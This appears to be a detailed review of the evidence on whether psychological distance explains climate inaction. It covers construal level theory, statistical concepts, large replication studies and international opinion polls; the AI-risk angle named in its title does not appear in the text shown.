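# Psychological distance and climate inaction: the evidence, and its use in explaining complacency about AI risk

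## The claim that distance keeps people from acting on climate change

Psychological distance is how far an event feels from oneself, here and now. Psychologists, campaigners and governments have used the idea to explain why many people who know about climate change, and even call it serious, do little about it. According to this "distance explanation", people fail to act on a hazard because it feels far away.

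Climate action here covers behaviour, intentions and policy support, whether it aims to limit climate change (mitigation) or cope with it (adaptation). It does not include concern, which is how worried people say they are. A person can worry a great deal and do nothing, or insulate the loft only to save money.

*Construal Level Theory and Psychological Distancing* (Wang, Hurlstone and colleagues, 2021) starts from the observation that people directly experience only the here and now. Everything else is at some mental distance from them, along four dimensions.

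| Dimension | Question | Feels far | Feels near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | When does it happen? | Sea level at the end of the century | This summer's heatwave |
| Spatial | Where does it happen? | For a New Yorker, a flood in Bangladesh | A flood in the New York subway |
| Social | To whom does it happen? | Farmers one will never meet | A sister whose crop has failed |
| Hypothetical | Will it happen at all? | A storm that may never come | A storm that looks almost certain |

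The dimensions of distance tend to go together, as in fairy tales, which happen long ago and in a far-off land. But for a reader in Oslo, a drought in Kenya this year is near in time and far in space. Distance is also subjective, so climate change may feel much more distant to one person than to a neighbour on the same eroding coast. The feeling can be accurate, too, since someone in a cool inland town who expects the worst damage to fall elsewhere may well be right.

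### From field theory to campaign advice

Wang and colleagues trace the idea back more than fifty years, to the psychologist Kurt Lewin's field theory. Its present form comes from Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, whose construal level theory holds that people think about distant things more abstractly than near ones. *A systematic review of the psychological distance of climate change* (Keller, Marsh and colleagues, 2022) dates the start of research on psychological distance as a separate construct to 2010.

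Advice to make climate change feel less distant was in print by October 2009, when the Center for Research on Environmental Decisions at Columbia University published *The Psychology of Climate Change Communication* (Shome and Marx, 2009), a guide for scientists, journalists, educators and political aides. The guide said that most Americans took climate change seriously but thought of it as remote in place and time. It recommended bringing the message "close to home" and making it "matter now", for example by telling American audiences about drought in the Southwest before drought in Africa, and New Yorkers about their own subway before Bangladesh. It claimed only that local examples "may" work better.

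A task force of the American Psychological Association reached a similar diagnosis in the same year in *Psychology & Global Climate Change* (Swim, Clayton and colleagues, 2009). It wrote that many people think of climate risks as uncertain, mostly in the future and geographically distant, "all factors that lead people to discount them". CRED later published a second guide with the non-profit ecoAmerica, *Connecting on Climate* (2014), which has a whole chapter on bringing impacts close to home.

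By 2015 the advice was less cautious. *Improving Public Engagement With Climate Change* (van der Linden, Maibach and Leiserowitz, 2015) offered governments five "best practice" insights from psychology. One was to present climate change as "a present, local, and personal risk". The article gave the example of American science agencies that were helping television weather presenters explain local impacts to viewers. The Association for Psychological Science, whose journal carried the article, publicised the advice in *Changing the Climate on Climate Change*.

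The technical unit of one working group of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, commissioned a communication handbook from Climate Outreach, a British organisation. *Principles for effective communication and public engagement on climate change* (Corner, Shaw and Clarke, January 2018) warned IPCC authors that talking about global averages makes "psychological distancing" easier, and told them to start from everyday life. The IPCC never formally endorsed the handbook, but the European Climate Pact, which has offered it to local and national authorities since April 2025, lists the IPCC as its author.

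Other bodies have passed the same idea to the public and to campaigners. The Australian Psychological Society built *The Climate Change Empowerment Handbook* around the acronym ACTIVATE, in which the second T stands for "Time is now", an instruction to show people that climate change is already here. The society's website still offered the handbook in October 2026. In *Bringing climate change into the here and now*, Climate Outreach told campaigners that for most people in Western nations the problem is neither here nor now. But it also cautioned, in a guide to managing psychological distance, that the job may be harder than swapping global examples for local ones, according to a summary by FDSD, a charity concerned with democracy and sustainable development.

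*The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) reviewed research on the distance explanation, along with communication guides for groups including health experts, transport workers and astronauts. Only 6 percent of the guides that recommended talking about local impacts mentioned that the strategy lacked solid evidence, according to the environmental news outlet Grist. Van Valkengoed told Grist that misreading had helped the idea spread, since later authors often cite an early British survey as if it had found the opposite of what it did.

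The idea also makes a good story. In 2020 Ben Newell, a cognitive psychologist at UNSW Sydney, wrote in PreventionWeb's *Climate change and the tyranny of psychological distance* that people who see climate change as distant may think of it more abstractly, "potentially impeding action". Three years later, in *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'*, he argued that it was time to move on from the idea. He admitted that he had often used it in talks because it starts a conversation, and warned against confusing "the narrative appeal with the scientific support".

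Many researchers still think psychological distance keeps people from acting on climate change. *Cognition in Climate Change* (2025) lists perceived distance among the main barriers to climate-friendly behaviour. *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* (2025) acknowledges the criticism but defends attempts to make climate change feel closer as "promising".

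### Four links

People who argue about the distance explanation are often arguing about different parts of it. It contains four separate claims:

1. People see climate change as distant.
2. Those who see it as distant are less concerned, and act less, than those who see it as near.
3. Making it feel nearer makes people act more.
4. The effect runs through abstract thinking: distance leads people to think about climate change in abstract terms, and the abstraction holds them back.

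Van der Linden and colleagues combined all four claims within a few pages. They wrote that most people regard the risk as distant, that this has led to deferred decisions, that policymakers should therefore stress what is local and present, and that a likely reason people discount the future is that they picture it more abstractly. None of these claims follows from the one before it, though the sequence sounds natural.

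Opinion polls can test whether people see climate change as distant. The share who do limits how much inaction distance could explain. If only a fifth of a population felt that climate change was far off, making it feel closer might still move that fifth to act, but everyone else's inaction would need another explanation.

The second claim is about correlation and the third is about cause and effect, so the correlation can be real even if attempts to exploit it fail. One reason is that people's attitudes may affect how distant they say climate change is, rather than the reverse. Wang and colleagues suggest that calling climate change distant may be a way of expressing scepticism: "it's not real, and even if it is, it won't affect me". A voter who dislikes carbon taxes might for that reason tell a pollster that the problem is far away, and a leaflet about floods in the next valley would not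 change that dislike. A third factor could also explain the correlation. People who habitually think ahead could feel closer to climate change and do more about it, without the feeling causing the action. Wang and colleagues therefore warn against treating distance as a "lever" for shifting people's views, and *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior* repeats the warning.

Surveys and experiments may also be about different things. Keller and colleagues point out that researchers who measure distance in a survey treat it as a fairly stable belief, while those who try to change it in a laboratory session treat it as a passing state. A belief formed over many years could easily have different effects from a mood brought on by reading a short text.

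Only experiments can test whether nearness makes people act. Researchers randomly assign people to read or watch different messages, so that any other differences between the groups are due to chance. In this field, "proximising" means presenting a hazard so that it feels nearer, for instance by showing its local and present effects.

Making climate change feel closer could prompt action for reasons unrelated to abstract thinking. A woman who learns that her street will flood may act out of fear, or because she will have to pay for repairs. Shome and Marx attributed people's focus on the present mainly to discounting, the tendency to give a cost or benefit less weight the longer it is delayed. If any of these were the cause, distance would be associated with inaction and reducing it would help, but construal level theory would not explain why. To test the theory's claim about abstraction,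 researchers have to measure how abstractly people are thinking as well as what they do.

Brügger, Morton and Dessai (2016) argue in *"Proximising" climate change reconsidered* that, on a strict reading of construal level theory, a change in distance alters what people base a decision on, but not necessarily whether they act. So the usual advice to make climate change feel closer relies on the theory for a prediction it doesn't make, and the failure of a campaign that follows this advice is poor evidence against the theory.

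### How to read the results

To understand the statistics researchers use to test these claims, suppose a psychologist surveys the residents of a small coastal town. Each resident rates how far away climate change feels, from 1 to 7, and ticks which of ten climate actions they took in the past year.

The correlation, r, measures how closely the two answers vary together. It runs from -1 to 1, and zero means no straight-line relation. Suppose r is -.30 for the town. The minus sign means that residents who feel more distance tend to act less. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with the other, here 9 percent. The tendency has many exceptions. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 60 percent of the residents who feel nearer than the median also act more than the median, compared with 40 percent of those who feel farther away.

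Now the psychologist runs an experiment. A hundred residents, chosen at random, read about flooding in their own town, and another hundred read about flooding abroad. All of them then rate their support for a carbon tax from 0 to 100. The local readers average 54 and the others 50, and within each group the scores have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 20 points. The standardised difference, d, is the gap between the averages divided by that spread:

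d = (54 - 50) / 20 = 0.20

By a common rule of thumb 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

Another two hundred residents would have given a slightly different result, and the confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. Here the 95 percent interval runs from about -0.08 to 0.48. (If the psychologist repeated the experiment many times, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true value.) The result is therefore consistent with a moderate benefit or with no effect. With a thousand readers in each group, the same d would have an interval from about 0.11 to 0.29. Researchers would call that result statistically significant because the interval excludes zero. Significance refers to the strength of the evidence, so a significant effect can still be too small to matter.

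To compare experiments with surveys, researchers often convert d into r. For groups of equal size, r = d / √(d² + 4), so a d of 0.20 becomes an r of about .10. In a survey, a negative r supports the distance explanation, but in an experiment on reducing distance, a positive r usually supports it. *Does psychological distance to climate change affect climate action?* (Langlais, Mauduy and colleagues, 2026) reports pooled estimates of r = -.24 for correlational studies and r = .03 for experiments.

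A manipulation check measures whether an experiment changed what it set out to change. Here, the psychologist could ask both groups, after reading, how far away climate change feels. If the answers are the same, the local article didn't make climate change feel closer, and the experiment shows very little about whether distance matters. If the local readers do feel closer to climate change but don't support the tax any more than the other group, the result counts against the claim that nearness leads to action. Some checks measure abstract thinking, which is not the same as felt distance. Brügger and colleagues, for example, gave students a text that referred to either the UK or the whole world, then had them sort thirty climate impacts into groups, on the reasoning that people who think abstractly use fewer and broader categories.

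A study of one town can't settle the question, so researchers use meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies into one estimate. That estimate can hide large differences between results. If the flood article gave d = 0.50 in coastal towns and d = -0.10 in inland towns, with equal numbers of each, the average would again be 0.20, which describes neither group. Heterogeneity is variation between results beyond what chance would produce. When it is high, the average is a poor guide to what the next campaign will achieve, and it is more useful to ask which audiences or methods account for the difference.

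Publication bias is the tendency of positive results to be published more often than null ones. If journals accepted experiments like the earlier one, with a hundred readers in each group, only when the confidence interval lay wholly above zero, every published d would be larger than about 0.28. The average in a meta-analysis of those studies would be too, even if the true effect were zero. Keller and colleagues tried to counter the problem by including theses. Meta-analysts also compare small studies with large ones. When the small studies report much bigger effects, one possible reason is that other small studies found nothing and were never published.

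## Laboratory tests of the theory behind the claim

The claim that distance holds people back by making them think abstractly comes from construal level theory. A "construal" is a mental picture of something, and it can range from concrete to abstract. In an example from *The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction* (Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues, 2015), a person can picture a slice of pie concretely, as homemade blueberry pie with a lattice crust, or abstractly, as a dessert.

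### From distance to judgement

According to the theory, people think abstractly about distant things because abstract ideas apply to more situations. For example, a request to "play some music" makes sense almost anywhere and in any century, while a request to "play a CD" makes sense only where CDs exist. A person thinking about a distant event therefore does better to keep the gist and drop the details. The theory holds that people do this whether the event is distant in time, space, social terms or likelihood, because all four distances are measured from oneself, here and now.

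*Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026), the largest test of the theory so far, illustrates it with a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks of well-dressed people celebrating a couple's love, but the day before, they wonder what to wear and how to get there from the hotel.

Abstraction should then change what people care about in a decision. The theory treats the desirability of an option (how good the result would be) as an abstract feature and its feasibility (how easy it would be to achieve) as a concrete one. Desirability should therefore matter more in distant choices and feasibility in near ones. For example, an academic who agrees in January to give a talk in November would think about the topic when agreeing and about preparing the slides in late October.

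Soderberg and colleagues describe a test of this idea by Todorov, Goren and Trope (2007), who asked people how willing they would be to sign up for promotional campaigns. Some campaigns were especially desirable and others especially feasible. When campaigns were unlikely to go ahead, and so hypothetically distant, people became more willing to sign up for the desirable ones and less willing for the feasible ones.

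Researchers call the change in abstraction the "direct" effect of distance, and the resulting changes in judgement and behaviour its "downstream" effects. Without the direct effect, the theory cannot explain the downstream ones.

### What the theory predicts about climate change

Brügger and colleagues pointed out that the theory predicts people will base their decisions on different things when climate change feels near, not that they will do more about it. According to the theory, when climate change feels far away, people rely on general considerations, such as their values or their doubts about whether it is real. When it feels near, they pay more attention to specifics, such as the price of a heat pump or their fear of a particular flood.

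A simple formula illustrates why average support might not change. Suppose householders rate a heat pump from 0 to 10 for desirability, D, and for feasibility, F, and that their overall support is

support = wD + (1 - w)F

where w is the weight they give to desirability. Let w be 0.7 when climate change feels distant and 0.4 when it feels near. An environmentalist with little money and a draughty old house gives the heat pump 8 for desirability and 3 for feasibility, so support falls from 6.5 to 5.0 as climate change comes closer. A sceptic with a new house and a government grant gives it 2 and 7, and support rises from 3.5 to 5.0. The message has discouraged one householder and encouraged the other, and their average is 5.0 either way. Fear could add a push towards action, but nothing in the theory guarantees that it will outweigh the cost.

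Campaigners usually have a simpler version of the theory in mind, that concrete examples move people and abstract thinking does not. Both versions hold only if distance changes how abstractly people think.

### Locking a door tomorrow or next year

The most widely used measure of abstract thinking is the Behavior Identification Form, which Vallacher and Wegner published in 1989 to study differences between individuals. It lists 25 activities and offers two descriptions of each. For "locking a door", the choices are:

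- putting a key in the lock
- securing the house

The Behavior Identification Form lists actions and asks people to choose between two descriptions of each, a concrete one of how it is done and an abstract one of why. For "chopping down a tree", the choices are "wielding an axe" and "getting firewood". A person's score is the number of abstract descriptions chosen. *Climate Change From a Distance* (2019), discussed in the next section, used this form to check whether abstract thinking goes with feeling distant from climate change.

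In 1998 Liberman and Trope gave 19 of the items to 32 people, asking some to imagine doing the activities tomorrow and others next year. Those thinking about next year chose more abstract descriptions. The standardised difference was large (d = 0.92), but its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.18 to 1.66.

Fujita and colleagues ran a similar test of spatial distance in 2006. They asked 68 students in New York to imagine having moved to a new apartment, either just outside the city (less than 3 miles away) or just outside Los Angeles (more than 3,000 miles away). The students then chose between descriptions of 13 activities in the new home. The Los Angeles group chose more abstract descriptions (d = 0.55, interval 0.06 to 1.03). In another experiment in the same paper, students watched a video and described what they saw. They used more abstract language if they believed it was filmed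 in Florence rather than Manhattan.

Wakslak and colleagues (2006) found a comparable effect with a quite different task. They showed people fragments of pictures and asked them to identify the objects, which requires seeing the whole rather than the parts. The fragments were practice for a longer test. People who thought they had a 5 percent chance of having to take it did better on the practice items than people who thought they had a 95 percent chance.

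In 2015, Soderberg and colleagues pooled 267 experiments from 106 papers in two meta-analyses, one of direct effects and one of downstream effects. They found a "reliable and medium-sized" effect in both, and reported that the effects held up across time, researchers and settings.

### Signs of missing results

Alison Ledgerwood, one of the researchers behind those meta-analyses, later co-wrote *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?* (Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood, 2021), which said the estimate for direct effects was probably too high. The paper noted that the 2015 analysis had put the effect of temporal distance on abstraction at d = 0.49 but had also found some evidence of publication bias. For all four kinds of distance together, the estimate was 0.51 in laboratory studies and 0.15 in online ones.

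They also listed earlier experiments that had used the Behavior Identification Form. Four with between 26 and 68 participants had found effects of 0.54 to 0.88, and one with 150 participants had found 0.34. A small study that covered both past and future had mixed results. The largest, an unpublished 2009 experiment by Bar-Anan with 897 participants, had found -0.18, meaning that people thinking about the more distant future chose slightly *fewer* abstract descriptions. Publication bias would produce this pattern, in which effects shrink as samples grow and the largest study goes unpublished.

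Small samples make this worse. Across 100 earlier experiments on the direct effect, the median total sample was 70, according to Calderon and colleagues. With 35 people in each of two groups, a difference reaches statistical significance only if d is at least about 0.48, so publication bias alone could produce an average that large. The pooled estimate of 0.49 for time is therefore much weaker evidence than it seems.

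Maier and colleagues tried to correct for the missing results in a 2024 preprint. As Calderon and colleagues describe it, the preprint reanalysed the 2015 data with robust Bayesian meta-analysis and put the direct effect near zero. Maier and colleagues also found far more positive results than the studies' statistical power could explain. (Power is the chance that a study will find a significant result if the effect is real. If twenty studies each have 30 percent power, about six should succeed. If eighteen do, some failures have probably gone unpublished, or researchers have tried several analyses and reported the one that worked.)

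The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack had reached a similar conclusion in 2022, in Replication Index's *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit*. Schimmack took 3,970 test results from 200 articles on construal level and estimated, from the strength of the published evidence, that 14 percent of all the tests researchers had run would have come out significant. A separate analysis of Trope's own articles also gave an estimate of 14 percent, although 74 percent of the reported results were significant. These figures are rough, because the program that collected the results also picked up tests unrelated to the theory.

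Replication Index's later post *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that the method Maier and colleagues used, robust Bayesian meta-analysis, can correct too much. The method fits many models to the data, some with a real effect and some without, and averages them according to how well each predicts the results. Suppose the models with an effect estimate it at 0.30 and get 40 percent of the weight, while those without one get the other 60 percent. The combined estimate is 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.12. The post argues that this averaging can pull an estimate towards zero after the starting assumptions have already done so once. If so, an estimate near zero is weak evidence that the true effect is near zero. The criticism concerns the method in general, but it is a good reason not to rest the case against the theory on Maier and colleagues' figure.

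New experiments avoid the problem if researchers commit themselves to publishing whatever they find.

### Seventy-eight laboratories

Calderon and colleagues organised such a test as a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan before they collected the data. Between July 2023 and October 2024, 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions tested 11,775 people. The contributors included Ben Newell, a UNSW psychologist who had by then argued for moving on from psychological distance as an explanation of climate inaction.

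To choose what to replicate, the organisers screened 106 earlier experiments that looked eligible and pretested five measures of abstraction by telling people to think abstractly or concretely. Only the Behavior Identification Form worked as intended on a computer, and it responded strongly to the instructions (d = 1.42). They left out tests of perception, such as the picture fragments, on Liberman's advice.

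The replication team repeated the 1998 and 2006 experiments to test distance in time and space, using materials from the original researchers. The team found no suitable original experiments for social distance and likelihood, so it adapted the same designs. Each participant took part in either the near or the far version of one of the four experiments. In the table, a positive effect on abstraction supports the theory.

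| Distance | Near version | Far version | Effect on felt distance (d) | Effect on abstraction (d, with 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Doing the activities tomorrow | Doing them next year | 0.98 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) |
| Spatial | A new home just outside one's own city | A new home near a distant city in the same country | 1.22 | 0.04 (-0.03 to 0.11) |
| Social | A person of similar age, same gender and shared interests | A person 20 years older or younger, of another gender, with no shared interests | 1.58 | -0.27 (-0.34 to -0.19) |
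| Likelihood | Helping a friend who has a 95% chance of moving | Helping a friend who has a 5% chance of moving | 1.98 | 0.03 (-0.05 to 0.11) |

In Sweden, for example, the near home was outside Gothenburg, less than 5 kilometres away, and the far one was outside Kiruna, more than 1,200 kilometres away. A 24-year-old British woman might read about Hannah, who was 26 and had a lot in common with her, or Paul, who was 44 and did not.

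The far versions felt much farther away, but they barely changed how abstractly people described the activities. The effect of time was less than a tenth of the 1998 figure. People thinking about next year chose 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19 on average, compared with 9.09 for people thinking about tomorrow, a difference of about one abstract choice for every three people. The effect also varied by item, with five of the 19 moving clearly in the predicted direction and five clearly in the opposite one.

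The effect of social distance was larger but in the opposite direction to the one predicted. People described the actions of someone *like* themselves more abstractly. A reviewer of the original plan had foreseen a possible reason, that abstract descriptions sound nicer. "Securing the house", for example, is more flattering than "putting a key in the lock". When the researchers asked other people to compare the two descriptions of each activity, those people rated the abstract ones as more positive by d = 0.75 on average. Participants seem to have given people like themselves the more flattering description. After the researchers controlled for this, the effect of social distance fell to 0.006.

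After the same adjustment, the results for time supported the theory slightly more. When the two descriptions were equally pleasant, the estimated effect was 0.12, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.19. The adjustment barely changed the estimates for space and likelihood, which were both 0.03.

The results varied no more between laboratories than chance would produce. Calderon and colleagues found no sign that country, language or testing online rather than in a laboratory affected the results. The effect on abstraction was also no stronger in laboratories where the manipulation had a stronger effect on felt distance.

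If the true effect of time is 0.08, the median earlier experiment had about a 5 percent chance of detecting it. None of the 100 had the 80 percent power that researchers usually aim for, which would take nearly 5,000 people. Schimmack had predicted an effect below 0.2 in the 2022 post, well before the first laboratory began testing.

### Smaller tests with different results

The most favourable modern result comes from Sánchez and colleagues, who registered their analysis plan and then tested 520 students at the University of California, Davis. To make the distance vivid, they had students pick the date one day or one year ahead on a screen, then spend a minute imagining what their lives would be like. They excluded anyone who chose the wrong date or later misremembered it, and analysed the remaining 485 students.

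Students thinking a year ahead chose an average of 13.88 abstract descriptions out of 25, compared with 12.60 for those thinking a day ahead. The effect was d = 0.28, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.46. For example, 79 percent of the first group described reading as "gaining knowledge" rather than "following lines of print", compared with 63 percent of the second.

The two studies' intervals overlap between about 0.10 and 0.16, so a small effect of time would fit both, even though their results appear to conflict. Vivid instructions may also produce a somewhat larger effect. Neither result is compatible with the 1998 estimate of 0.92. Sánchez and colleagues tested only time.

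A broader test found less support for the theory. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), presented to the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science, repeated 20 randomly selected published studies, each with 2.5 times as many participants as the original, for a total of 6,513. Nineteen failed to replicate, and the average effect was below r = .10, or roughly d = 0.20.

A study with about 325 people, the average in the audit, would detect a true d of 0.20 less than half the time, so some of the nineteen failed replications could have missed small effects. But if all twenty effects were that large, and success was judged by statistical significance, about nine replications should have succeeded. The audit also selected its targets at random, which makes it harder to object that the replicators chose an unusually weak one, as critics could with any single replication.

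### The defence of the theory

*Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science* published the 78-laboratory study and two commentaries on it. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* defends the theory and blames the results on flaws in the replication. It argues that many participants were inattentive, that some were not reading in their native language, and that some translations lost the original meaning. It also says that the manipulations of distance were confusing, weak or mixed up with how positive the descriptions were, and that the manipulation checks did not check the actual manipulations.

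The last complaint has some merit. Participants rated the distance of a scenario from a different experiment, rather than the one they had just imagined, answering questions such as how close or distant "something taking place tomorrow" feels. Almost anyone will agree that tomorrow is closer than next year, but that doesn't establish that locking a door next year felt distant to someone working through a list of 19 chores.

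The other complaints explain less. About 17 percent of participants failed a question about the instructions, but excluding them hardly changed the results. The estimate for time stayed at 0.08, though its interval now just included zero. If poor translations had hidden a sizeable effect, the results should have differed by language, and they didn't. The positive wording was a real flaw, but correcting for it removed a backwards effect of social distance without producing the effect the theory predicts.

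The commentary also reanalyzes some of the data and reports a new replication, and both show an effect of temporal distance. Calderon and colleagues found one too, so the dispute about time is mainly over the size of the effect. Evidence about time cannot show that the other three dimensions have an effect unless one assumes that all four work alike, which is part of what the experiments were testing.

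*Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, the other commentary, raises questions about design and measurement but focuses more on how psychologists should revise theories as evidence accumulates. It avoids calling the result a success or a failure. That is reasonable advice for theorists but less useful to a city council deciding whether to pay for a campaign based on the theory.

Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one measure, which covers only part of what the theory means by abstraction. A person could describe door-locking in the same way at any distance and still think of distant events in broader categories, or attend more to their causes than to their effects. They also cite work suggesting that a modified version of the form may detect larger and more reliable effects of time. The theory could therefore still be right, but most of the famous early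 results relied on the same form that Calderon and colleagues used, so its defects count against those results too.

The participants were 21.6 years old on average, and 69 percent were women. Such a sample is weak evidence about how a retired homeowner thinks, but its makeup can't explain the failure to reproduce results that earlier researchers had obtained largely from students. The time gap is a better objection, because Soderberg and colleagues found larger effects when the near and far dates were farther apart, and the end of the century is much farther away than next year. A proper test for climate change would use gaps of decades and ask about floods or heating bills instead of chores.

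The 78-laboratory study didn't test downstream effects on judgement or behaviour, and studies that did have had mixed results. Eyal, Liberman and Trope reported in 2008 that people judge wrongs more harshly and good deeds more favourably when these are distant, but Gong and Medin found the opposite in 2012. Žeželj and Jokić then ran four large experiments to resolve the disagreement. Their *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment* reports no systematic effect of distance in time, but an effect of social distance that agreed with the 2008 result.

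### If the effect does not run through abstraction

The replication figures limit how much abstraction could contribute to climate inaction. In a simple linear model, the effect of distance on behaviour through abstraction is the effect of distance on abstraction multiplied by the effect of abstraction on behaviour. A d of 0.08 is about r = .04, so even if abstract thinking completely determined behaviour, the effect through abstraction would be only .04. If abstraction had a strong but more believable influence of .5, the effect would be .02. The limit would be higher if climate change, with its longer time spans, affects abstraction more than household chores do, but that would need to be demonstrated. Until then, there is little support for the explanation that van der Linden and colleagues offered governments, that people discount the future because they picture it abstractly.

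People who see climate change as distant could still do less about it, and making it feel nearer could still move them to act, even if abstraction is not the reason for either effect.

Construal level theory was the main reason for treating time, place, social closeness and likelihood as versions of one thing. Without it, campaigners cannot take evidence that an early date makes people act as evidence that a nearby place will too, and researchers have to test the advice to "reduce distance" separately for each of the four.

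If a message about local flooding fails to raise support for a carbon tax, the theory's defenders can argue, following Brügger and colleagues, that it changed people's reasons for acting and not their overall willingness to act. But according to the theory, people's reasons change because they think more or less abstractly. Anyone who makes this argument now has to measure people's reasons and show that they changed.

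## Surveys of how distant people think climate change is

Van Valkengoed and colleagues gathered 27 opinion polls to find out whether people see climate change as distant, and concluded that most people think it is happening now and close by. UNSW lists China, the United States, Britain, Australia and the European Union among the places covered.

The clearest support comes from 12 of the polls. *Do we really think climate change is a distant threat?* (Reynolds, 2024) reports that consistent majorities in these polls think climate change has already begun or will begin within a few years, both in their country and in their local area. Grist notes that as early as 1997, 48 percent of people in a Gallup poll said that global warming was already happening.

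An early British survey of 1,822 people by Spence and colleagues, which later authors have often misreported, fits the same pattern. More than half of the respondents expected climate change to affect where they lived, and fewer thought developing countries would bear most of the harm. Keller and colleagues classify the respondents as seeing climate change as near in time, space and likelihood, with mixed answers on social distance.

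Other polls in the collection are weaker evidence. Two of them are the 2019 and 2021 rounds of the World Risk Poll, in which 41 percent of people worldwide called climate change a "very serious threat" to people in their country over the next 20 years. Someone could give that answer while expecting the harm to come more than a decade later, in a part of the country they never visit.

The poll is more useful for showing how few people reject the threat altogether. In the latest round, reported in Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Alone together* (2026), Gallup interviewed more than 143,000 people in 140 countries and territories during 2025. Forty percent called climate change a very serious threat to their country within 20 years and 35 percent called it somewhat serious, while 11 percent didn't know. Only 13 percent saw no threat, and they include people who don't believe in climate change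 at all.

The combined 75 percent is the highest in the poll's four rounds, up from 69 percent in 2019. Much of the rise came from China, where Gallup used online interviews in 2023 and 2025, so the interview method may explain part of it. In high-income countries, the share choosing "very serious" fell below half for the first time, to 49 percent. Between 2023 and 2025 it dropped by at least 10 points in eight of these countries, including Britain, Spain and Canada. The answers probably also reflect politics and people's other worries, since climate change did not get farther away in those two years.

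The Reuters Institute's *Climate change and news audiences report 2024* measured distance in time more directly. It asked roughly 1,000 people in each of eight countries when the more serious consequences of climate change would come. On average, 48 percent said they were happening now, 12 percent said in 10 years, 10 percent said in 25 years, and 21 percent said in 50 years, later still, or never. It is therefore a slight exaggeration to say that most people think the serious consequences are already happening, though 60 percent think they are happening now or will come within a decade.

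The average also covers large differences between countries. Sixty-eight percent of Brazilians said "now", compared with 52 percent of Japanese, 40 percent of Pakistanis and 34 percent of Indians. The survey was online, so it left out people without internet access. In India and Pakistan it reached only people aged 18 to 55, probably the better-off and more urban among them. In *What makes climate change feel distant?*, Ejaz, Kubin and Fletcher (2026) examine the reasons for such differences using evidence from eight countries in the Global North and South.

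### How the wording changes the answer

Polls that appear to ask the same thing can make the same public look near or far.

| Question, in short | Who answered | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is climate change having an impact on your everyday life? | Europeans, Americans, Chinese | 82%, 76% and 98% said yes | Reynolds |
| Has climate change already had a significant impact on you? | Britons | 21% said yes | Reynolds |
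| Is it having a large impact on your own health? | Britons, Americans, Indians | 18%, 28% and 59% said yes | Reuters Institute |
| When will the more serious consequences come? | Indians | 34% said now | Reuters Institute |

Someone who pays more for olive oil after a drought in Spain could say yes to the first question and no to the second. The Indian figures are more puzzling because they come from the same survey. Indians were the most distant of the eight publics on the question about dates, yet most of them said climate change was having a large impact on their health, which few Britons said. Some Indians may think climate change is already harming their health but expect the "more serious" consequences later. A researcher who had asked only one of the two questions would have misjudged their views.

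The word "mostly" causes a subtler problem in academic surveys. Keller and colleagues point out that several questionnaires ask people whether the impacts of climate change are mostly close or mostly far away. A woman in Valencia who expects floods in her own street and equally bad ones in Pakistan feels close to climate change, but she would have to disagree that it is "mostly affecting the area where I live", so the researcher would count her as distant. A survey of 587 Swiss pupils used that statement and found that they saw climate change as spatially distant.

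A similar item appears in a survey of France, Germany, Norway and Britain described in *Emotional reactions to climate change*: "The impacts of climate change are mostly going to be felt in other countries." Norway has fewer than six million people. Even if climate change harmed all of them, most of the people it harmed would live elsewhere, so a well-informed Norwegian should agree with the item, however near the danger feels. The survey also has a flaw that works in the other direction, because it left out the items on place and people for anyone who had said there was no such thing as climate change. This removed some of the respondents most likely to call it distant.

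Even the same people can seem close to climate change on one scale and distant from it on another. In *Climate Change From a Distance*, two samples of Australians, each with just over 200 people, completed two measures. In the first, they agreed or disagreed with statements such as "I don't see myself as someone who will be affected by climate change", and overall their answers placed climate change close to them. In the second, they placed the impacts on sliding scales, rating them as close in time and likelihood but distant in space and social terms.

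Asking about near and far effects separately works better. When researchers asked 1,316 Peruvians how badly climate change was affecting each of 12 places, from their own neighbourhood to the whole world, they rated the effects as severe in most of them. A question that made them choose between "mostly here" and "mostly there" would have hidden this. Fesenfeld and Rinscheid took a similar approach to time, asking more than 9,000 Germans and Americans whether climate change was a serious problem today and, separately, whether it would be one for future generations. They classed people who said yes to both as seeing high urgency, and people who said yes only to the second as seeing low urgency. This method also separates sceptics from people who accept climate change but expect it late, two groups that other scales tend to combine. In both countries, respondents on the whole saw climate change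 as near in time.

### Worse for other people

The evidence that people see climate change as distant is strongest when they compare themselves with others. In one of the surveys Keller and colleagues reviewed, 972 Germans rated the health risk from climate change as lowest for themselves and highest for the world population. Swiss and British respondents in another rated global risks above local ones. American engineering students expected climate change to harm nature soon and themselves last.

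*Meta-analytical evidence of a self–other discrepancy in climate change-related risk perceptions* (Bergquist, Sandlund and Bjälkebring, 2026) pooled 83 results of this kind from about 70,000 people in 17 countries. In 81 of them, according to idw's *Most people believe climate change primarily affects others* (2026), participants rated their own risk below other people's or below the average, and the gap was widest among Europeans. The two exceptions came from farmers in China and South Korea whom climate change had already hit.

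The result is so consistent that it is hard to dismiss as a quirk of wording, but it is easy to read too much into it. A person who rates their own flood risk at 5 out of 7 and other people's at 6 shows the discrepancy without thinking of floods as remote. Rating one's own risk as lower can also be correct. If one household in ten sits on a floodplain with a 90 percent chance of flooding, and the other nine have a 10 percent chance, the average risk is 18 percent and nine households in ten are right to say theirs is lower. Europeans who rate their own risk below that of people in Bangladesh may also be right. About 65 percent of participants rated their own risk as lower (Gilliver, 2026), so a sizeable minority did not.

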